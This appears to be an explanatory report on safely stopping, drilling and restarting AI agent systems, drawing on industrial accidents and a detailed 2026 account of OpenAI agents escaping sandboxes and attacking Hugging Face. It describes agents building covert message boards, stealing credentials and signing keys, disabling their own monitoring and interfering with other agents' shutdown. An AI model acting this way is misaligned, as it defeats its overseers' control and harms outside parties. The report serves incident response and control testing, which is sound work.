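The finance director has to sign off before the invoice agents run again. Reconciled records show that the company has repaired the damage, but the director also needs to know what has changed since the agents last ran. If nothing has, the same fault may return within the hour.

If the engineer cannot find the cause, the company may still be able to restart with tighter limits. The agents could prepare payments for clerks to release, or pay only established suppliers. The calculation that justified the stop also applies to restarting, but waiting does more harm as the backlog grows.

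Restarting in stages limits what the company loses if the director is wrong. The stages below assume that the agents pay at their usual rate and that staff check every payment against independent records.

| Stage | Agents running | Payments to check | Time needed | Fault rate that the stage would reveal 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 30 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 300 | 30 minutes | 1% |
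| 3 | 200 | 3,000 | 75 minutes | 0.1% |

The last column is based on the chance of seeing no bad payments. If 5% of payments are bad, the chance that 60 in a row are good is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If every payment in the first stage were bad, the company would lose at most £90,000. The first two stages add about 2,000 invoices to the backlog, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

These figures assume that the fault occurs at random. Google's faulty feature did no harm for two weeks because nothing triggered it, so a staged restart during that time would not have revealed the fault. The company should therefore also test the agents on the invoices that caused the original trouble, with every payment directed to one of its own accounts.

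Anthropic added a test of this kind after its models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice target to find hidden text. The new test is a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, which shows whether a model will break the rules to solve it. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that finding the most worrying behaviour in advance is still hard. A model that passes the new test has stayed within the rules in one known situation, but it may still break them in others.

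The person who approves a restart should not be the one who most wants the system back. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards on the company's most capable models, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This separates the advisers from the decision-makers, but the leaders who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue.

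### How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted in August 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

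By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and monitor more of what ran in them. Jobs that run model-written code now need stronger isolation, and breaking into one job or supporting service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Many jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. That order makes sense because this work can produce evidence about whether the rest is safe to restart.

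OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run at that point. It wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs first, much as the invoice company would try ten agents before 200. But it did not say what results would be good enough to go ahead with the largest one.

Anthropic briefly paused its own tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and paused those at outside organisations for longer. Before resuming its own tests, it built a classifier to automatically detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and searched the records of recent tests for earlier escapes. It found that models had exploited wrongly configured environments, but found no harm to systems outside them.

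Outside testers had to accept a set of working practices before Anthropic let them resume. These include:

- checking before every test that the environment has no internet access, unless the test needs it;
- having the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real test begins;
- confirming that the task has a solution, since a model that cannot finish a task may look for a way around it;
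- monitoring the model continuously and ending the test if it goes beyond its permitted scope.

Someone could check whether a tester has met most of these conditions, but OpenAI's "more evidence of alignment" is harder to check. Anthropic was less exact about its own training. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and had restarted most of them by 31 August, while others waited for human review or a newer classifier.

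Human reviewers can wrongly dismiss real problems. Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. It required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it returned to training. Even so, the company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

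### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

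This is stronger evidence than a quiet period would have been, because someone was looking for failures. But the tests could reveal only weaknesses those agents were able to find, and "trivially" does not rule out routes that take more effort. The two OpenAI coding agents that disabled their own alerts or monitoring did so within a week of the restart. Both were doing ordinary coding work, so neither incident shows that training restarted too soon, but the monitors were part of OpenAI's argument for restarting.

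On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

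### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

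Anthropic will delay training beyond the January date if it is not yet satisfied with its safety and security, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). A fixed date alone would let training begin before the safety and security work was finished.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as meeting its conditions, and that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It accepts that the schedule moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The objection still seems right about the restart. Investors can hold Anthropic to its statement that it delayed training, but they have no published standard for judging whether it was ready to begin. *We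 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes remedies that include laws requiring outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Such an evaluator could see both the conditions for a restart and the evidence that the company had met them.

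## Testing the procedure and training the people who use it

Once the agents are running again, most of the equipment for stopping them sits idle. A network change may close the route that the engineer's emergency login uses, or the bank may change its number for freezing an account, and nobody will notice because nobody uses either on an ordinary day. Regular proof tests are meant to find these faults, but a poor test can pass a broken device for years.

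BP's refinery in Texas City had an alarm on a drum to warn operators if the liquid inside rose too high. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This showed that the alarm worked if the float rose, but not that liquid would lift the float. The alarm did not sound on the day of the refinery's 2005 explosion, and investigators later found a defect in the float, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The manufacturer's test, which raised the liquid, might have revealed the defect.

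Faults that a test cannot reveal build up over the years. Suppose a device develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and the yearly test cannot reveal a fifth of those faults. After ten years, there is about a 4% chance that the device has one of these undetectable faults, even if it has passed every test.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The Chemical Safety Board focused mainly on the blowout preventer, a tall stack of seals on the seabed that the crew could close around the drill pipe. As a last resort, the blind shear ram, a pair of blades in the stack, could cut through the pipe and seal the well.

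The preventer had four emergency ways to close its blades. A crew member could press a button that closed them and then disconnected the rig from the well. A "deadman" system closed them automatically if the preventer lost electricity, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Another automatic system closed them if the top section of the preventer came loose, and an underwater robot could close them from outside.

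The deadman had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod. Either could close the blades alone, but both had wiring faults. In the blue pod, the faulty wiring had probably drained a battery that the pod needed to work. In the yellow pod, a crucial valve had two magnetic coils, either of which could open it, but faulty wiring made them cancel each other out when both were on. The valve probably opened that night only because a second battery was flat, so one coil had no power and could not cancel the other.

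The board's simulation suggests that oil and gas began entering the well at about 8.51 p.m. The driller investigated an odd pressure reading at 9.31. When the crew closed a first seal at about 9.43, drilling mud, seawater and gas were already coming up onto the rig. That seal leaked. At about 9.47 they closed another, which held, but the gas already above it kept rising, and the first explosions came at about 9.49. Somebody pressed the emergency disconnect button between 9.52 and 9.56, with no apparent effect, presumably because the explosions had cut the cables.

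The deadman then probably fired, and the yellow pod closed the blades. By this time, pressure inside the pipe had buckled it and pushed it off centre in the preventer. The blades cut only part of the pipe and let the oil out again, minutes after the crew had sealed the well. The board calls this the most likely explanation, though earlier investigations reached other conclusions about whether the deadman worked that night.

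If the board is right, better wiring tests would not have sealed the well, because the blades could not cut an off-centre pipe. The crew might have sealed it by acting sooner. They took about 52 minutes to close the first seal after oil and gas began to flow in, and the preventer's designers had never intended it to stop a full blowout.

### Why the tests had missed the faults

The rig's staff tested the preventer every week. But the test closed the blades at low pressure with no pipe in the way, and it used a different valve from the one the deadman needed. US regulations did not require anyone to test the emergency valve or the deadman.

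The regulator began requiring deadman tests after the accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned in 2014 that the tests could still miss the same faults, because a test of the whole system succeeds if either pod works. If each pod has an independent one-in-ten chance of being broken, 18% of preventers have one broken pod and 1% have two. The test would then pass 18 of every 19 preventers with at least one broken pod.

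Cameron, which made the preventer, had a better test at its factory. It tested all four computers separately, two in each pod. Technicians cut the electricity and communications, waited 30 seconds to check that the deadman did not fire too early, then cut the hydraulic pressure to check that it did fire. They repeated the test in the opposite order. Neither pod's wiring could have passed Cameron's procedures. The board found no record that anyone had tested the yellow pod's valve after its last rebuild.

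The invoice company can test its safeguards in the same way. An engineer can stop payments in three ways: through the harness, by cutting the connection to the bank, or by revoking tokens. If a drill uses all three at once and the payments stop, two of them may still be broken, so the company should test each with the other two switched off. Its automatic trip has a limit of £30,000 a minute to unfamiliar accounts, and the company should check that the trip fires at £31,000 and does not fire at £29,000.

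### From the meeting room to the live system

The easiest test to run is a desk walkthrough, in which the people who would respond use the runbook to talk through an invented incident. This can reveal mistakes in the plan. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used a thicker pipe than its sealing blades could reliably cut. The rig's owner, Transocean, had a workaround: cut the pipe with a second, stronger pair of blades, then close the sealing pair. But the deadman could operate only the sealing pair. Anyone comparing the workaround with the deadman's instructions could have found this gap, although the rig was using a thinner pipe on the night of the accident.

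The organiser of a walkthrough should withhold the cause at the start. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. The SANS Institute suggests rehearsing two or more serious incidents in the same week, which would show whether the plan needs the same person to handle more than one incident at once.

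A walkthrough does not show whether anything works, because people only say that they would restore the backup. The next step is to restore it on a separate machine, preferably by having someone who did not build the system follow the written instructions. If the restore takes 11 hours and the company has promised to be running again within 8, it learns about the problem without delaying any payments.

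After that, the company can deliberately switch off part of the live system. Google has done this since 2006 in a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. The first exercises were intentionally easy, with teams writing safe tests of their own services. Google admits that some of these tests were not very useful, but they got people to take part. Later, Google switched off the servers that managed its source code, then simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking down a data centre.

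*Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's account of the programme in Communications of the ACM, describes what went wrong in the simulated earthquake. The earthquake was set close to the headquarters, so the organisers disconnected the offices there as well as the data centre. Some teams had tried to keep their services running by moving them to their office computers, but this failed because the offices were offline too. The loss of the data centre also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their computers. Staff elsewhere needed to take over the emergency alerts, but the system for redirecting them was down. The engineers could not work, so they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafes.

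Google also tested its emergency communications plan. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line held only 40. When a data centre needed diesel for its generators, nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending process they were supposed to use, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

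The hardest test is an unannounced full stop. Google has shut down several groups of data-centre machines and some offices without notice, and says its staff resolved most of the scenarios without difficulty. For the invoice company, this would mean stopping all 200 agents on a working day, with only the organiser and the finance director knowing it is a drill.

### The stand-down drill

An AI agent complicates these tests because it might obey an order to stop even when the controls that should force it to stop are broken. Homeland Security News Wire published a proposal for a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. Under the proposal, agents would get access to systems only after passing the drill while working as a team.

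Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests a version for internet providers that would also suit the invoice company. Staff give a test agent several harmless tasks, including a message waiting to be sent and a queued update. Halfway through, they withdraw its permission. They then check whether the queued work and any helpers the agent started have stopped, whether its credentials still work, and whether the logs recorded all this.

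The invoice company could run this with ten of its £1 test agents, using the same model, software and instructions as the real ones. One has a payment pending at the bank, another has scheduled a payment for the afternoon, and a third has started a helper. The engineer first orders the agents to stop. If they stop, they won't use their old tokens, so someone should try the tokens by hand to check that they were revoked. A second run should cut off the agents' access without notifying them. In both runs, the person checking the results has to wait until the afternoon to see whether the scheduled payment goes out.

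The group test should include a partial stop, in which the engineer stops five of the ten agents and checks whether the others pick up their work. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that in experiments on 17 AI models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs and 8.4% of control runs. The same agents might behave differently in an accounts department than in a controlled experiment, but a drill with a single agent could not reveal whether agents interfere with each other's shutdown.

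The work also has to continue without the agents. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that defence organisations should show under stress that staff can keep essential functions running on their own. During the drill, the invoice company's clerks can pay the urgent invoices by hand.

### What to time

After the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents on 28 July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, Eurasia Review reports. Whether that is fast depends on what the agents could have done in an hour. The total also doesn't show how long each step of the response took, and it excludes any time the agents had been misbehaving before anyone noticed.

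A drill can time each part separately, because the organiser knows exactly when the trouble started. The last column gives invented results for the invoice company.

| Stage | From | Until | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The organiser introduces the fault | Somebody reads the alert | 6 minutes |
| Decide | Somebody reads the alert | An authorised person orders the stop | 4 minutes |
| Cut access | The order | The bank accepts its last payment from the agents | 2 minutes |
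| Confirm | The last payment | Independent records show that no agent is running | 9 minutes |

If every payment had been bad, the first three stages would have cost the company £720,000. Halving the time to notice would save £180,000, while halving the time to cut access would save only £60,000, so the company should improve its alerts before it buys a faster switch. The nine minutes of confirmation would add £540,000 to the loss only if the cut had failed.

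These times will be misleadingly short if every drill takes place during working hours. The SANS Institute asks security teams whether anyone would get a page within an hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The company can test this by starting a drill at that time.

### How much a run of successful drills proves

Suppose the company carries out 30 full stops and all work. If one stop in ten failed on average, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 10%. It cannot claim much more, because it would still get 30 successes 21% of the time at a failure rate of 5%, and 74% of the time at 1%.

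To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 stops without a failure, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of tests, if none fail. If one stop fails, the company needs about 470 in total to make the same claim, although it would do better to repair the fault and start counting again.

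At one a month, 300 full stops would take 25 years. A program that stops a £1 test agent every hour could complete 300 stops in 12 and a half days. But it would test only the software, and 300 nearly identical stops on a quiet network provide little evidence of what happens when all 200 agents are busy. The calculation depends on the drills resembling the emergency, and a major software update makes earlier results less relevant.

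The reliability of blowout preventers is also hard to prove by testing. A Norwegian industry guideline sets a target of less than one failure in 100 attempts to seal a well, but no such target for cutting pipe. Nobody could prove a failure rate that low for cutting pipe by making 300 test cuts, because each cut can damage the blades. The industry relies mainly on factory tests and manufacturers' figures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board adds that even one failure in 100 is hard to achieve once the calculation includes the crew, who have to notice the problem and press the button.

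### Pilots who knew what was coming

People can also pass a test without being ready for an emergency. Airline pilots regularly practise a standard set of emergencies, and they usually know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), a NASA research psychologist and two airline pilots, tested whether those skills carry over to less predictable situations. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises their study.

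In one study, researchers put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency twice, once in the familiar form and once unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly.

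Eighteen pilots is a small sample, but comparing each pilot's own results across versions removes differences in general ability. The unexpected versions may have been harder for other reasons too, so surprise may not explain the whole gap. The researchers concluded that pilots had plenty of practice in responding to emergencies but little in recognising them and choosing the response.

A later simulator experiment tested a remedy by training one group of pilots with unpredictable and varied problems and another with predictable ones. The first group applied its training better to an unexpected situation, while the two groups performed about equally well in the control tests.

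The invoice company should therefore vary the cause of the problem in its drills. An engineer who has been through ten drills in which the agents were at fault will probably blame them in the next incident, even if a thief has altered the supplier database. In some drills, the right response should be to leave the agents alone, and a few drills should be false alarms.

### Hospitals without their computers

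Hospitals have downtime procedures for when their electronic records are unavailable, and these typically involve paper forms and telephone calls. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017) searched 80,381 reports of patient safety events and found 76 that explicitly involved such an outage. The reports covered three years at a large health system in the US mid-Atlantic region and included planned outages, according to Davis in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*.

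In 35 of the 76 reports (46%), staff either did not follow the downtime procedure or had none to follow. They carried it out successfully in only 21. Laboratory orders and results were the subject of 37 reports, and medication of another 11. Common problems included identifying patients and passing on clinical information.

Staff file a report when something goes wrong, so an outage in which the paper forms worked would probably not appear. The 46% is therefore not the failure rate of downtime procedures across all outages. The study also can't show how many of the events a procedure would have prevented. It is better evidence that some hospitals had plans their staff did not use, and others had no plan for the situation they faced.

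Later work supports this. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* that most hospitals are not adequately prepared. For *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 staff at an English hospital that had lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. Staff relied mainly on their own workarounds, although the hospital had formal guidance. The hospital recorded no actual harm to patients, but staff disagreed about how close it had come to a major incident. This was only one hospital, and its workarounds may have been better than the guidance. If so, a drill could have shown this with less disruption than a real outage, and the hospital could have rewritten the guidance.

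### Whether live tests are worth the trouble

Live tests can cause harm. Google's exercises take up hundreds of staff for several days, and have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Every test must have a plan for undoing it, and a team of experts from different departments must review it. Staff in a command centre monitor all the tests and can reverse one that goes wrong. Google may first try a completely new test in an isolated copy of the system, although such copies can differ enough from the live system to give misleading results.

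For the invoice company, stopping every agent for half an hour costs about £6,000, so four drills a year cost £24,000. Suppose one drill in 50 also goes badly wrong and costs £100,000, which adds £8,000 a year on average. If the practice saved five minutes in a real incident where every payment was bad, it would save £300,000, and the drills would pay for themselves if such incidents happened more often than about once every nine years. If only 5% of payments were bad, incidents would have to happen more than twice a year for the drills to pay for themselves, and the company would do better with one full stop a year and frequent small tests.

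The case for live tests is weaker where a test could cause irreversible damage. A hospital should not switch off its records system without warning during an operation, and a drilling rig cannot cut its drill pipe for every test. Operators can still test the parts separately, use a spare or a simulator for the dangerous step, and run the full procedure when a planned shutdown makes it safe.

A paper exercise costs almost nothing, but it may leave managers overconfident. Before Google first tested its communications plan, anyone checking the documents would have found one. Google excuses services from a test if it already knows they would fail, because another outage would reveal nothing new. However, a team cannot skip a test by saying that its service would pass, according to Communications of the ACM.

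## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, step by step

Between late June and late July 2026, OpenAI's staff faced most of the decisions described so far. They had to judge whether an alert justified a stop, repair a service that agents had taken over, choose when to restart, and work out whether their own agents had broken into another company's systems. They did some of this well, but the agents got back onto the internet within two days of the main repair, and OpenAI did not discover that they had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

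Most of the dated evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Hugging Face has described its own response, and METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour during part of the incident. All times are in UTC.

### How it began

OpenAI trained and tested its models in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. Agents could still install software through Artifactory, a store of software packages that many sandboxes shared. On 8 May an agent received a task that was unintentionally impossible because it relied on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but left a file there in the process. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a file it needed. More agents found these notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through Artifactory.

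Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using this improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the board. It does not say what the team did with its observation. The invoice company could reduce this risk by keeping a single log of odd agent behaviour, however harmless it looks, and having the duty engineer read it before judging an alert.

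### 27 June: the right cause and the wrong conclusion

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

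The responders had correctly identified the cause. They may have found it reassuring, since agents normally scan networks in a hacking test, but these agents were scanning through a shared service outside the test. Under the invoice company's procedure, the same finding would have put the agents in the "suspected" column, and the engineer would have stopped them.

Stopping would probably have been cheap too. Suppose a day's pause cost $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and repairs after agents took over a shared service cost $1 million. Pausing would then be worth it if the chance of a takeover was above 5%. Responders had just found agents using a package store to move around the network, so they had good reason to think the risk was higher than that.

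If they wanted more evidence first, they could have listed every account created since the trouble began. The list would probably have included the two administrator accounts, which were at most about a day old. OpenAI does not say whether anyone checked, and the agents kept their access for eight more days.

### 5 to 7 July: a repaired server and the same agents

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory overloaded it, and it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This sequence kept the evidence and was close to the one recommended for the invoice company.

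A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01.16 on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the credential that many sandboxes shared and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect.

The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00.06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

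The server had changed since the tests last ran, but the agents still shared a service that could reach the internet, and many of their tasks were as hard as before. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board.

The model that did most of the damage had not changed either. It had been in training while the first message board and internet route existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels of this kind. Wiping the board did not remove what the model had learned. Anthropic had dealt with bad habits in Mythos Preview by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but the leaders of OpenAI's response had no reason to consider doing the same because they did not yet know that the board mattered.

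OpenAI's timeline lists three early attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt service, all of which failed. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because even if each attempt had a one-in-three chance of succeeding, all three would fail about 30% of the time. A better test would have been to have agents look for a way out under close supervision, as OpenAI did before a later restart.

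### Hugging Face contains an unknown attacker

Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using login details that its users had left exposed online and flaws in the systems that process its datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood study, reports that about 700 agents took part. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests.

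Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company noticed the break-in while using AI to sort through security signals, several of which together pointed to an intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, removed the attacker, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, advised users to replace theirs and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

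Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. It saw many thousands of actions coming from many short-lived sandboxes, apparently run by software for security research, but could not identify the model. It did not need to, because closing a flaw and replacing keys work equally well against a criminal or a runaway test. Its main disadvantage was that it could not stop the agents at their source.

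The weekend may have delayed the start of the response. In OpenAI's timeline, the first secrets leaked from Hugging Face at 04.38 on Saturday 11 July, and agents were still copying its data at 00.54 on Monday, more than 44 hours later. Hugging Face does not say that the weekend caused a delay, but it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

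The agent also behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things," according to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account (Fortune, 2026). An attacker that breaks nothing causes no outage to alert anyone. By contrast, OpenAI found the July compromise of Artifactory only because the agents had crashed it.

A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, and nobody has explained why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, a day before the company cut off access. A responder watching the traffic could easily have concluded that a countermeasure had worked.

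### The trouble with commercial models

Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on the company's own machines.

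The company advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. Investigators should also avoid relying on the model they are investigating, but Hugging Face did not know which model that was. Having models from different developers ready would let investigators compare their conclusions, or switch models once they know which one was involved.

### 17 July: a customer's question

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under 16 July.) The question was sensible, but OpenAI also had good reason to ask whether the attacker was one of its own tests. Hugging Face had just described a swarm of agents apparently running security research software. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken over an internal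 service, and hacking tests had since resumed.

OpenAI does not mention anyone making this connection. A quick search of its own logs might not have revealed it, because the agents had sent much of their traffic through other companies' services. But Hugging Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so if the two companies had compared records on 17 July, they might have identified the agents three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have stopped the agents before they gained wider control of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

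For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the model behind the attack was American. Blaming the wrong source could have had serious consequences. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### 19 July: five and a half hours

OpenAI's next alert came on a Sunday, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based.

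| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12.03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory |
| 14.43 | Agents steal more access tokens and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15.59 | Agents take full control of a machine outside their sandbox |
| 16.48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account |
| 17.34 | Agents solve one of the test's challenges |
| 17.37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
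| 00.55 on 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account |

Responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI does not say when anyone first read the alert, so it is impossible to tell how much of that time passed before responders noticed the problem and how much they spent deciding what to do. The agents read the secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. If responders had seen it promptly and followed the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later, they would have paused the runs well before then.

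The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents used them, but anyone with them might have been able to interfere with the tool that had raised the alarm.

The agents had also found a way to regain administrator access. On 13 July, agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory readable without logging in. They used it to create a new administrator token.

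Revoking every token in use would not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key can make more. Responders have to replace the key and search for copies of it. The recorded theft happened after the team repaired Artifactory on 5 July, so the team could not have responded to it then, but it went unnoticed for six days. The invoice company's runbook should therefore explain how to replace the key that signs its agents' tokens, as well as how to revoke the tokens.

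The agents that found the material used a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had stopped only the main model on 13 July, these agents could still have picked up what it left behind.

### 20 July: how OpenAI found out

Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, which OpenAI does not name. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in.

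This was suggestive, but Hugging Face had also been replacing credentials as a precaution, so it might have changed those two anyway. Hugging Face's records were stronger evidence because they contained both the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the attacker had gone unidentified for about a week, which fits the published dates.

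OpenAI learned that its agents were the attackers by trying to warn a possible victim. If the invoice company finds a supplier's password among its agents' files, it should likewise warn the supplier. The warning protects the supplier, who may know something that reveals the cause.

### Ten days of containment

OpenAI contained the agents in stages, starting with the test they had been taking and ending with the models.

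| When | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17.37 | Active ExploitGym runs | The agents' administrator accounts, and an incomplete block on new runs |
| Early on 20 July | Six groups of programs that agents had launched, 311 repositories (storage areas) they used for messages, and 22 administrator accounts they had created | Network routes out of the sandboxes |
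| Later on 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, outbound network access from the sandboxes, and access to Artifactory | The same models in other work |
| By 23 July | All work using the main model's family, according to internal reports | One little-used checkpoint |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main model and models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
| 29 July | The remaining checkpoint | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

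The company also began rebuilding the affected group of machines, along with its database and storage. That was wiser than repairing them, given how much access the agents had.

The invoice company's procedure would have cut outbound access near the start. OpenAI first stopped the runs one group at a time and restricted the network the next day. Stopping only the runs was reasonable while responders thought the problem was limited to one test. Once they knew that agents controlled machines outside the sandbox, cutting the network would have protected other companies from any run they had missed.

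OpenAI does not explain how it stopped work on 25 July that staff had already reported shut down by 23 July. The earlier report may have been incomplete, or the later step may have covered more models. Either way, the checkpoint found on 29 July shows that the earlier report was wrong about at least one copy.

Staff who look only for activity can easily miss a little-used copy, so it is more reliable to start from a list of every saved copy and confirm that each one is off. OpenAI later moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

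### How METR and Redwood investigated

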